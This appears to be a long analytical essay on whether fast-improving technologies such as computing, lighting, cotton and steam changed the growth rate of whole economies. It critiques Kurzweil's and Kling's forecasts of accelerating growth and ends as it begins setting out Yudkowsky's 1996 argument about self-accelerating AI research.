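Total American output grows faster than output per person because the population grows too. Total output has grown by an average of 3.1% a year since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), enough to double every 22 years. The first estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 was an annual rate of 3.4%, and Axios reported in November that the government had raised it to 4.3%. Quarterly growth often moves that far from the average, so one such quarter is weak evidence about the trend.

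### The Solow paradox

The economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Reed College's *Case of the Day* traces the line to the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987. The observation became known as the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox.

*Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that growth in American output per hour fell from 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2% between 1979 and 1997. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.2% to 0.3% a year by 1994. Meanwhile, in Nordhaus's figures, the price-performance of computers doubled more than once a year from 1985 onwards.

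*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reviewed the most common explanations for the paradox. The first is that computers made up a small share of GDP and of the capital stock. Computers can be on every desk and still be a small part of a country's capital, because buildings, vehicles, factories and power lines cost so much more.

Much of what firms spent on computers only replaced old ones, because computers become obsolete quickly. *The Productivity Payoff of Computers* (Bakos, 1998) cites estimates that information technology accounted for 30% of new capital investment. Suppose computers lose 30% of their value each year and other capital loses 5%. If firms keep putting 30% of their investment into computers, computers will settle at only about 7% of the capital stock.

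Another explanation is that statisticians may have overstated the growth in computer output when they adjusted prices for quality. A "hedonic" price index estimates what buyers pay for features such as speed and memory, so a better computer at the same price counts as a price cut. Some economists thought these indexes fell too fast, which made output appear to grow faster than it did. If they were right, computing should have been expected to have a smaller effect on the productivity statistics.

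The small share explains why computers had not raised growth much by 1987, but not why growth had fallen. Jones finds that the whole slowdown after 1973 came from slower growth in total factor productivity rather than from less capital or education, and that nobody has convincingly identified the cause. Computers were therefore adding something to an economy that was slowing for other reasons, and Solow's remark doesn't separate these two facts.

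### The speed-up of 1995 to 2004

Growth in output per hour rose from 1.6% a year between 1973 and 1995 to 3.0% in the late 1990s. Economists measure computing's part in this by growth accounting, which counts two effects. Firms that use computers give each worker more equipment, and firms that make computers become more productive themselves:

contribution = (computers' income share × growth in computer capital per hour worked) + (computer makers' sales as a share of output × their productivity growth)

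For example, suppose computers account for 4% of income, computer capital per hour worked grows by 15% a year, and computer makers' sales equal 3% of output. The growth in computer capital then adds 0.6 percentage points to annual economic growth. If productivity in computer making grows by 12.8% a year, that adds another 0.4 points, for a total of 1 point. That is large for an economy growing by 2% or 3% a year, but it depends on shares that can change.

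*The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) attributed about two-thirds of the speed-up in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s to information technology. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) compared three periods. The table gives its results for American businesses outside farming, rounded, in percentage points a year.

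| Period | Growth in output per hour | Contribution of information technology | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–95 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2004–12 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

By this estimate, information technology accounts for about half of the speed-up. The earlier figure was higher partly because it covered only the late 1990s, when firms were investing most heavily in computers. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2008), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, also found that information technology drove the first part of the speed-up and mattered less after 2000.

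Growth accounting may understate computing's contribution. If a retailer used computers to reorganise its warehouses, economists would count the resulting productivity gain under "everything else". But even if computing caused the entire speed-up of 1.5 percentage points a year for nine years, it raised output by about 14% over what it would otherwise have been. Growth in output per hour then fell back to its earlier rate. That pattern looks much more like a rise in the level of output than a permanent change in its growth rate.

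The speed-up also didn't raise growth to a record rate. Output per hour had grown by 3.3% a year between 1948 and 1973, when computers made up a far smaller part of the economy. The speed-up didn't come right after a change of paradigm either. Microprocessors were more than twenty years old by 1995, so if they caused it, they did so through falling prices and new uses.

Economists who had studied the speed-up closely expected more of it to last than did. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected productivity growth of about 2.4% a year for the next decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the actual rate from late 2007 to late 2019 at 1.5%. Jorgenson later became more cautious and, with Ho and Samuels, projected that total output would grow 1.75% a year from 2012 to 2022, according to the Cato Institute's *Understanding Growth Slowdown* (2015).

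American productivity growth has since recovered. From late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 it averaged 2.2% a year, the same as its average since 1947. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) estimates a higher recent trend of 2.5%. If that continued, growth would rival that of 1997 to 2005 but still be slower than in the 1950s and 1960s.

### Computing's share of income

The share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers has fallen for most of this century. Jones and Tonetti report that it rose from around 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. The share stayed in single digits for roughly half a century, while the number of transistors on a chip rose about 50-million-fold.

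Falling prices held down computing's share of total income because businesses did not increase their use of computing fast enough to compensate. If computing gets 20% cheaper each year and total income in current dollars grows by 4.5%, the amount of computing must grow by 31% a year to keep its share constant. With growth of 25%, which would be exceptional in any other industry, the share would still shrink by about 4% a year.

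If computer capital per hour grows by 15% a year, the fall in the share from 4.3% to 3.0% cuts its contribution to growth from about 0.65 percentage points a year to 0.45.

Computing's share has not always fallen. Computers earned almost nothing in 1945, so new uses must have outweighed falling prices for most of the following fifty years. Jones's 2015 paper found that spending on equipment as a whole had stayed at a steady share of GDP since 1960, while the price of equipment relative to other goods had fallen by more than a factor of three. That fits an elasticity of substitution close to 1, higher than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks. The recent decline in computing's share is therefore evidence of weak links, but it doesn't show that the share must always fall.

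### Does GDP miss the gains?

Kurzweil accepts that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s but argues that the measurements are wrong. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes his argument from *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In 1963 MIT bought an IBM 7094 computer for $3.1 million, or about $30 million in 2023 dollars. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful, yet it adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP, and many digital services add almost nothing because they are free.

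The smartphone example rests on a confusion between spending and output after inflation. A phone adds only its price to total spending, but statisticians calculate real growth using price indexes that adjust for quality, so they count at least part of the improvement as extra output. They can't reasonably count all of it at 1963 prices. At those prices, even a phone only 100,000 times as powerful as the IBM machine would be worth $3 trillion. Nobody values a phone that highly, because people put the extra calculations to much less valuable uses than the first ones.

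Free services are a more serious problem, since they have no price to adjust. Kurzweil values them by the time people spend on them. American adults who used social media spent an average of 35 minutes a day on Facebook in 2020, and that time, valued at the minimum wage, comes to $287 billion a year. For all social media in 2019, he estimates a value of more than $1 trillion, compared with advertising revenue of $36.1 billion.

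But users give up time that some of them would have spent on something equally enjoyable. Television was also free to viewers with an aerial. A fair comparison would subtract the value of whatever social media replaced.

The amount is also too small to support the argument. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2019, so $1 trillion was less than 5% of it. If all that value had appeared since 2004, the year Facebook began, counting it would have raised growth by only 0.3 percentage points a year.

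Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, asked how much output the statistics would have to miss to explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, American output would have been about $3 trillion a year higher by 2015. The largest existing estimate of the uncounted benefits of the internet was less than a third of that. Syverson also found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of rich countries, and that the slowdown was no larger in the countries that made or used the most information technology. If uncounted digital goods explained the slowdown, we would expect it to be larger in those countries.

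An error in the level of output doesn't affect measured growth unless the error gets bigger relative to the economy. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, looked for such a change and found that official statistics had understated the improvement in computer hardware both before and after 2004. Since American factories made more of this hardware in the earlier period, correcting the error raises growth more before 2004 than after, which makes the productivity slowdown slightly worse.

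They treat services such as Facebook and internet search differently, as things that make free time more enjoyable. These benefits are real, but they don't show that businesses are producing more from the same labour and capital. FAI similarly notes that gains missing from everyone's taxable income can't help repay government debt. Kurzweil may therefore be right about well-being, but that would not support a claim about the growth of world product.

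Experiments give better estimates of what free services are worth. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers asked people how much money they would need to go without a service, and made some Facebook users give up Facebook. The median user wanted about $48 for a month without Facebook in 2016, or $576 a year, compared with the roughly $1,500 a year per user implied by Kurzweil's time-based method. In *GDP-B* (2019), Brynjolfsson and other colleagues calculated that counting the benefits of Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth.

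People valued other services far more. The median person wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. These answers were hypothetical, and adding them together is questionable because the services overlap, but they are the best evidence for Kurzweil's view. The total for 250 million American adults is about $7.4 trillion, or 38% of GDP in 2017. If all of that value had appeared since 1995, it would have added about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth.

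That would be an important correction, but it mixes two measures of value. GDP values other goods at their market price, not at what people would demand to live without them. By the second measure, clean water, electricity and antibiotics would be worth far more than people pay for them, and their arrival would have raised earlier growth too. Hanson's historical series already includes De Long's large allowance for new goods since 1800. Adding a further allowance only for recent inventions would make growth appear to accelerate because the method of measurement changed partway through the series.

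### How large would the error have to be?

Suppose official figures show world output growing by 3% a year from 1995 to 2026, while the true rate is higher. The gap compounds over the 31 years:

| True growth rate | True output in 2026, as a multiple of measured output |
|---|---|
| 4% a year | 1.35 |
| 6% a year | 2.4 |
| 30% a year | about 1,400 |
| 60 times as fast, doubling every 4.7 months | about 10²³ |

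Statisticians would have to miss nearly 60% of world output for even a doubling of the growth rate to go unrecorded. The correction for search, email and maps is only about a quarter of the correction needed to reveal such a doubling, even if the same 38% is applied to the whole world, including the billions of people who had less access to those services. A rise as large as the one Hanson associates with a new growth mode could not have gone unrecorded, because the world would now be producing 10²³ times as much as the accounts show, yet its use of energy, steel and food has grown by ordinary amounts.

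Mismeasurement could therefore hide a modest speed-up in growth, perhaps even a return to 1960s rates in rich countries, but not a new growth mode.

### Would growth have fallen without computers?

Growth might have slowed without computing, so a steady growth rate doesn't show that computing made no difference. In a May 2026 talk, Jones suggested that great inventions may have kept growth at 2%, and that AI may turn out to be the latest. Conversable Economist makes the same suggestion about inventions since 1870 as a whole.

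In 1870, when income was about $3,000 per person, growth of 2% added $60 per person a year. By 2014 it added more than $1,000. Inventors and businesses had to find about 17 times as much extra output per person each year to keep the growth rate constant, so growth might have slowed without a technology as useful as the computer.

The growth accounts support this up to a point. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found that everything apart from information technology added only about 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1974 and 1995. In the postwar decades, when computing was tiny, productivity growth from all sources had been above 3% a year. So the other sources weakened greatly, and information technology supplied about half of the growth that remained.

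But one can't simply subtract computing's contribution to find out what would have happened without it. Firms would have spent the money on other equipment, and many chip designers would have worked on something else. Those alternatives would presumably have been less productive, but nobody knows by how much.

Jones and Tonetti estimate a broader counterfactual, in which American businesses automated no further tasks after 1950 but the machines they already used kept improving at the historical rate. In their model, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 disappears. Productivity would have risen by about 12% instead of 140%.

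The estimate covers tractors and industrial robots as well as computers. It also depends on a low elasticity of substitution and on a measure of past automation that the economists obtained by questioning ChatGPT and call "heroic", so the exact percentage deserves little confidence. The mechanism matters more than the percentage. When tasks are complements, better machines soon yield diminishing returns unless people also find new tasks for them.

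On this account, computing helped sustain growth because businesses kept finding new uses for it, first in payroll, then in design, then in retail logistics. New paradigms made each new use cheaper. The industrial growth mode may well have needed a succession of technologies like computing to continue, even though none of them changed its doubling time.

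## Did earlier fast-improving technologies change the growth of whole economies?

Lighting, cotton and steam each grew or improved much faster than the economies around them, but none changed the growth of a whole economy on its own. The world economy's doubling time did fall in the same period, from about a century in 1750 to about 20 years by 2000. That change was slower than in any of the three technologies, and it came from many industries.

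### Lighting

William Nordhaus studied the cost of light a decade before he studied the cost of computing. BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he burned 9 kg of wood, then an eggcup of sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the light from each with a meter. He used such measurements to work out how much light people in different periods could get for their labour. The table shows the results as the length of time one modern bulb would take to give the same amount of light.

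| Source of light | Light from 60 hours' work |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Tallow candles, 18th century | about 10 hours |
| Carbon filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten filament bulb, 1920 | 5 months |
| Ordinary bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years |

The total gain is about 500,000-fold, though part of it comes from higher wages rather than cheaper light. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) separates the two effects for Britain. It gives prices in pounds of the year 2000 per million lumen-hours. A million lumen-hours is about what an old 100-watt bulb gives off in a month of continuous use. The last column is the price multiplied by the paper's figure for use per person, divided by income.

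| Year | Price | Use per person (lumen-hours) | Spending on light as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | 0.2% |

Lighting went through a series of paradigms, much as computing did. Gas made from coal displaced tallow candles between the 1810s and about 1850. Kerosene brought better light to poorer households from the 1860s, and electric bulbs arrived in the 1880s. The gas industry responded with a much brighter lamp, so electric light became cheaper than gas only in the 1920s, more than 40 years after the invention of the bulb. Electricity kept the price of light falling but hardly accelerated the fall. The price halved about every 15 years between 1850 and 1900, every 13 years between 1900 and 1950, and every 18 years after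 that.

The succession of lighting technologies also didn't depend on each one supplying tools for the next. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) point out in their *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* that oil lamps needed better ships for hunting whales, gaslight needed better mining, and the light bulb was part of Edison's wider work on electricity. A series of S-curves can produce a long, rapid fall in price even when the technologies have little to do with one another.

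Light's share of spending rose at first because people responded strongly to lower prices. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that in the 1860s a 10% fall in price led to 17% more use. By 1950 it led to only about 5% more, and light's share shrank. Light contributed most to growth between 1850 and 1900, when it took about 2% of income and got about 5% cheaper each year. This added roughly 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, while income per head grew by 1.5% a year. By the late twentieth century the contribution was closer to 0.02 points.

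Fouquet and Pearson also tested the direction of influence and found that income affected the use of light but not the reverse. I wouldn't put much weight on this, since a statistical test on three centuries of rough data could easily miss a small effect. *Seven centuries of energy services*, an earlier paper from the same research, puts the rise in total use of light since 1800 at 25,000-fold, compared with 40,000-fold in the later paper. Cheap light also had benefits beyond its effect on lighting budgets. Bresnahan and Gordon note that it let people do more in the evenings and made winter work easier.

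Official statistics missed most of the fall in the price of light. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), Nordhaus found that traditional price indexes overstate the growth in this price by a factor of 900 to 1,600. But correcting even a 1,600-fold error, spread over two centuries and applied to 2% of spending, adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to measured growth.

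### Cotton

British cotton output rose about 125-fold between 1770 and 1841, or 7% a year, which means it doubled every ten years. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) puts growth in the national economy at 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.7% from 1780 to 1831 and 2.4% from 1831 to 1873. At those rates, the economy would double in 116, 41 and 29 years.

Unlike lighting, cotton became a substantial industry. By 1841 it produced about 5% of national income, not counting the raw cotton and other materials it bought. Even so, estimates put its contribution to national productivity growth between 1780 and 1860 at only 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points a year.

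Spinning improved as suddenly as computing has at times. Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning machine in 1769, and Samuel Crompton's "mule" followed a decade later. In *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles During the Industrial Revolution*, Harley used the account books of Manchester firms to trace prices. Adjusted for inflation, a pound of fine yarn cost 761 pence in the late 1780s and 112 pence in the late 1790s. The price halved every 3.6 years, nearly as fast as the cost of computing fell between 1975 and 1985.

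Cloth got cheaper much more slowly than yarn, because weaving did not improve until the 1820s. Weaving rose from 12% of the price of a standard piece of printing cloth in the early 1780s to 48% in the early 1820s, although the charge for weaving was almost the same in real terms. This was Baumol's cost disease within a single industry. Weavers benefited greatly for a time, and one remembered families bringing home up to five times their earlier pay. Inventors eventually mechanised weaving, as Coey's argument about bottlenecks would predict, but power looms only began to have a large effect on prices about 40 years after yarn prices started to collapse.

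Harley concludes that cotton was too small, and its links to other industries too weak, to have lifted the whole economy. Exports let the industry grow far larger than British demand alone would have allowed, but they also limited the national gain. By 1841 about 60% of output was exported, so foreigners got much of the benefit of lower prices.

### Steam

Steam had much wider uses than cotton machinery, and it went through several designs. Thomas Newcomen's engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, cut this to 12.5 pounds. High-pressure engines needed about 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. (Crafts's paper prints these figures as coal per year, which must be a slip.)

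Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how many percentage points steam added to annual growth in output per worker. His method counts both the extra engines and their falling costs, as Oliner and Sichel's does for computers.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
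| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The early figures are tiny because Britain had few steam engines. In 1830, they supplied 160,000 horsepower, no more than water wheels did, and made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. Water power was still cheaper for many purposes. In the version published in 2004, Crafts estimates that steam's effect peaked about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

By the middle of the nineteenth century, steam had a large effect on growth. Crafts's national figures imply that output per worker was then growing by a little over 1% a year, so steam supplied about a third of that growth between 1850 and 1870. More than two-thirds of steam's contribution came from railways, a new use for steam rather than a better way of driving a mill.

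Crafts's estimates leave out any help that steam gave to inventors in other fields. This help was probably small before 1850, because inventors had developed all the main textile machines for other kinds of power. It may have been considerable later, when steadier engines allowed larger factories and steamships allowed countries to specialise more. Including these effects would raise the estimate of steam's total contribution but make the delay look even longer.

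### Can a fast sector announce a new growth mode?

A fast sector might be an early sign of a new growth mode even if it doesn't cause one. Hanson saw one possible sign in scientific journals, whose growth since 1750 roughly matched the later pace of the whole economy. This suggested to him, though "only weakly", that the industrial mode was really a new way of spreading knowledge through networks of specialists.

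The match is less impressive next to other series from the same period:

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific journals | from 1750 | 15 years |
| Steam horsepower, Britain | 1760–1830 | 14 years |
| Cotton output, Britain | 1770–1841 | 10 years |
| Use of artificial light, Britain | 1800–1900 | 11 years |
| Railway capital per worker, Britain | 1830–50 | 3.4 years |

Steam fits Hanson's 15-year industrial mode as well as scientific journals do. Hanson was looking for a doubling time between 6 and 15 years and had several measures of science to choose from, so it isn't surprising that something matched. Important discoveries had doubled every 20 years, American engineers every 10, and journals only every 30 before 1750. Someone in 1850 who used railways to predict economic growth would have expected the economy to double every three or four years. But after 1870,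 railway capital per worker grew by only 0.4% a year.

Fast-growing sectors are far too common to be a good sign of a new growth mode. Any industry that starts from nothing and becomes large must at some point have grown much faster than the economy. Bresnahan and Gordon name four landmark inventions that each founded a new industry: Edison's light bulb, Ford's Model T, the television picture tube and the Apple II computer. None of them led to a new growth mode. Hanson counts only two changes of mode in two million years, so at most two groups of fast-growing sectors can have been forerunners of one.

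The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argues that printing foreshadowed the Industrial Revolution as computing foreshadows the next one. Printing is a better candidate than cotton in one respect, because it could help people in every trade learn from others they had never met. But it spread through Europe from around 1450, about three centuries before the Industrial Revolution. If a gap that long is allowed, almost any fast-growing activity of the Renaissance would count as a precursor. China had also printed books for centuries before Europe did, yet it did not industrialise first.

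Comparing computing with printing doesn't give a usable date either. If computing has the same lead as printing, the next revolution should come around 2250. Hall could reasonably answer that history now moves faster and we should count the gap in doublings of the economy. The three-century gap was a third of a doubling at the farming mode's fitted rate, or about three doublings at the pace of 1750. At today's pace of about 20 years per doubling, the same gap would last 7 to 60 years. Electronic computers date from the 1940s, so the new growth mode should have started by about 2005.

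People who lived through the Industrial Revolution couldn't reliably pick out the important changes. In 1787, the Scottish merchant Patrick Colquhoun led a delegation of cotton manufacturers to London to ask for help against Indian imports. They warned in their petition that the industry could be "broken down in a moment". By 1814, as Mokyr recounts in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, Colquhoun was writing about the progress of manufacturing with "wonder and astonishment", and gave steam engines much of the credit. He was right that steam engines were important, but at the time they added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. Mokyr adds that nobody in 1815 could have known whether the progress would last, and that some economists expected it to stop.

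### What was different about the industrial change?

The gains of the Industrial Revolution came from many industries. Cotton accounts for just over a third of the estimated productivity gains in Britain's modernising industries between 1780 and 1860. Wool, iron, canals, railways and shipping supplied the rest. Farming mattered too, because it was such a large part of the economy. On the usual estimates, income per head rose by 65% between 1760 and 1860, but without the gains in farming it would have risen by only 31%. Historians disagree about how large the farming gains were. If they were small, national growth during the cotton boom was even slower than these estimates suggest.

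The most widely used technologies also took up more of the economy as they got cheaper. The annual cost of a steam horsepower fell from £20 in 1800 to £4 in 1910, yet the share of national income earned by stationary engines rose from 0.1% in the late eighteenth century to 2.2% after 1870. Railway revenue rose from 1% of GDP to 6%. Light's share fell after 1850 because households wanted only a limited amount of light, whereas businesses kept finding more uses for engines.

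Invention also continued in other fields when progress in one technology slowed. Mokyr regards this persistence as the revolutionary part, since earlier bursts of growth had ended in stagnation. British total factor productivity grew by about 0.75% a year both from 1831 to 1873 and from 1873 to 1899, even though steam's contribution fell by almost half after 1870. Crafts estimates that growth was close to zero from 1899 to 1913, but he thinks the choice of dates exaggerates the drop and that the underlying trend weakened slightly at most.

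How widely a technology was used would probably have been a better sign of lasting change than how fast any one industry advanced, but widespread use also came late. In 1870, mining and cotton still used almost half of Britain's steam power, and farming and most services used hardly any.

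## Where do singularity arguments run the two ideas together?

Singularity arguments run the two ideas together when they convert a rate of technical progress directly into a rate of economic growth. Kurzweil did this in 2001, and the economist Arnold Kling later worked out what it implied for American incomes. The forecasts were far off. The flaw was detectable at the time, because the rule behind them doesn't fit twentieth-century growth either.

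### Kurzweil's forecast for the economy

Kurzweil claims that the rate of paradigm shifts, or how often new technologies arrive, doubles about every decade. Towards the end of his 2001 essay he makes the same claim about how fast economic output grows, writing that "the underlying rate of growth will continue to double approximately every decade". He connects these two different claims only by saying that growth will speed up "because the rate of progress will continue to accelerate".

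He does describe a mechanism, in which falling prices for computing, memory and communication cut costs in every industry. One oil company reduced the cost of finding a barrel of oil from nearly $10 to less than $1 during the 1990s. A bank could process a transaction for one cent over the internet, compared with more than a dollar through a teller. This is the right sort of evidence because it shows computing improving work outside the computer industry. But each example is a saving on one task, and such savings run out, since a bank that spends one cent on a transaction can save at most one more cent on it.

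Kurzweil's statistics covered only a few years. Growth in American output per hour had risen from 1.6% a year before the mid-1990s to 2.4%, and then to an annual rate of 5.3% in one quarter of 2000. He concluded that productivity was reaching the steep part of an exponential curve, and that the growth rate had been rising all along, but too slightly for people to notice.

An exponential has no inherent "knee" where it takes off, because the apparent one depends on the vertical scale. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, draws the same exponential on four vertical scales, and the knee moves from time 70 to time 7. A rising growth rate would also have been noticed. If the rate had doubled every decade to reach 3.5% in 2000, it would have been 0.1% in 1950 and 0.003% in 1900. American output per person actually grew by about 2% a year throughout the century, and total output grew faster.

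In the essay, Kurzweil also writes that share prices "should triple" if investors replace their linear outlook with an exponential one, which would add $40 trillion to the $20 trillion that shares were then worth. He didn't expect this to happen at once, but he predicted "a strong continuing updraft" over several years.

The tripling doesn't follow from his rule. In the simplest formula, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate of dividends:

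price = dividend / (r − g)

Suppose investors require a 7% return and expect growth of 3.5%. Share prices triple if expected growth rises permanently to 5.8%. But if growth doubles every decade, it reaches 7% after ten years and keeps rising, so any finite price would be too low. Investors who expected to be much richer would probably demand a higher return before they saved, which would push prices back down, so faster growth could raise share prices or lower them.

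### Kling's arithmetic

Kling (2005), in *Kurzweilomics*, explicitly states the missing step from innovation to productivity growth. Innovation drives productivity growth, he reasons, and Kurzweil says the rate of innovation doubles every decade, "which to me would imply" that productivity growth doubles every decade too. Growth of 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005, his starting point, would become 7% a year in the decade to 2015 and 14% in the decade to 2025. Output per worker in 2025 would then be 7.3 times its 2005 level (1.07¹⁰ × 1.14¹⁰), and average income would rise from $35,000 to more than $250,000 in 2005 prices.

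The arithmetic is right, but the link holds only if the average innovation always adds the same percentage to output. On Kurzweil's account, the rate of innovation rose 32-fold between 1950 and 2000, yet output per hour grew by about 3% a year at both ends of that period. Either innovations did not become 32 times as frequent, or the average one added about a thirty-second as much to output, in percentage terms, in 2000 as in 1950.

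Kling was less committed to the forecast than a reader might assume from the figures. He was sceptical about artificial intelligence, and he still disliked the government taking on obligations it might not be able to meet. He mainly wanted to know whether the economy could outgrow the cost of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He thought it would have done so if output per person rose more than fivefold by 2025.

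Kling then cites Hanson, whom he credits with "a more elegant mathematical model of technological change" and "an even more striking forecast". This description merges the two ideas completely, because Hanson's model contains no measure of technology, only total output, and doesn't imply that growth rises steadily from decade to decade.

The two forecasts also differ year by year. In one scenario that Hanson plots, the next mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by only 6%, for example from 4% to 4.24%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Growth of 2% in 2025 does not refute Hanson's pattern, and growth of 14% would not have confirmed it.

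### How the forecasts turned out

Kurzweil's essay treats 3.5% as a "speed limit" that the economy could safely exceed. FAI takes this to mean that growth should have been at least 3.5% a year from about 2002. The table compares this rate and Kling's figures with official American data.

| Forecast | Forecast figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: growth of total output from 2002 | at least 3.5% a year | above 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021, up to 2024 |
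| Kling: growth of output per hour, 2005–15 | 7% a year | about 1.5% a year |
| Kling: growth of output per hour, 2015–25 | 14% a year | just under 2% a year |
| Kling: output per hour in 2025 | 7.3 times the 2005 level | about 1.4 times |
| Kling: income per person in 2025 | 7.3 times the 2005 level | about 1.3 times |

The figures behind the last row need to be compared at the same prices. FAI compares output per person of $44,000 in 2005, which it labels as 2009 dollars, with about $70,000 today. That would be a rise of 59%, but the two figures use different price bases. At 2017 prices, output per person rose roughly 30%, from about $54,000 in 2005 to about $70,000 in 2025. Kling's forecast would have put the 2025 figure at nearly $400,000.

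Neither of the years with growth above 3.5% supports Kurzweil's prediction. FAI attributes the growth in 2004 to the start of the housing bubble and that in 2021 to the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil also predicted that recessions would be "shallow and short lived", but the worst one since the 1930s came seven years later. The S&P 500 index of large American companies first lost about 40% of its value, and did not reach three times its January 2001 level until 2021, even before adjusting for inflation.

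Kling's starting rate was slightly too high, but this explains little of the error. Starting from 3.1%, the growth rate in the decade to 2005, would still have implied nearly a sixfold rise.

FAI reports that Kurzweil left the paragraph about the 3.5% limit out of later reprints. In *The Singularity Is Near* he instead repeated World Bank forecasts of faster world growth. Those forecasts were high largely because China and India were catching up with richer countries, which they could do with existing technologies. In 2024 he acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" and blamed the statistics, but that can't account for a gap this large.

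### Where the doubling every decade comes from

The chain of argument starts from the claim that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. Kurzweil's best-known evidence for faster change is the plot that puts the first cells, writing and the computer on one line. Its vertical axis shows years until the next milestone, not performance or output, so the plot can't show how much any milestone added to the economy.

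The line doesn't show a rate that doubles every decade either, since that would make a curve on this plot. Each gap is about half the time from the milestone to the present, so the gaps halve whenever that time halves. This takes 500 years when going from 1,000 years ago to 500 years ago, but only a decade when going from 20 years ago to ten.

In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the journalist Kevin Drum exposed the difficulty by extending Kurzweil's line, which stopped about 30 years before the present, to the previous month. If the trend had held, major inventions would have been arriving about a week apart by then. The writer Kevin Kelly added in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium) that such a plot would have put the singularity at "now" whenever someone drew it.

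Kurzweil told Drum that nobody can validly extend a line on this kind of plot, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present can't run into the future. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, repeats the point to Kelly and writes that these plots serve only to show past acceleration. For forecasting, he prefers a chart of how long people took to adopt inventions from the telephone to the mobile phone, with ordinary dates along the bottom.

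This is a fair answer to Drum, but it weakens the case for faster economic growth. Adoption times measure how fast products spread. If people take up a product in half the time, it contributes the same total growth over half as many years. For growth to double permanently, equally important products would also have to arrive twice as often.

The milestones are also weaker evidence than they look. Kurzweil says that fifteen separate lists show the same acceleration, but Modis, who collected them, disputes that they are separate. One list came to him without dates, so he added them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Both drew heavily on the other twelve. One of those twelve was a biology professor's class assignment on a web page that has since disappeared. Kurzweil reached fifteen by adding a list that was the average of thirteen others. Only one list, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic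 calendar", covered the whole period with its own dates.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, notes that Kurzweil's own list omits gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease, the periodic table, railways and the telegraph. Becker doesn't think Kurzweil left them out on purpose, and blames the same bias towards recent events that Sandberg describes. Omitting railways matters particularly for a claim about growth, because they accounted for most of steam's contribution to British productivity in the mid-nineteenth century.

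Modis's own forecasts have problems too. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update he wrote twenty years after his original article, notes that an exponential trend predicted great milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. An S-curve puts the next one around 2033. But Modis decides what counts as a milestone. Someone else could reasonably include the smartphone or the rise of deep learning, which would make the exponential look better.

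Modis (2012) also fitted an S-curve to the American economy. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* reports that the curve matched past output about three times as well as an exponential did, and predicts that growth would slow progressively from 2013. Instead, output per hour has grown faster since 2019 than it did in the twelve years before. Modis expected the economy to saturate like a single technology, just as Kurzweil expected it to accelerate like computing, so both applied a curve from one kind of quantity to another.

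### From faster computers to infinity

A different argument starts with computers that do research. In November 1996, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in radical technology. Computer power doubles every two years. Once computers do the research as well as people, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. Each doubling makes the researchers think twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long on the calendar:

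2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

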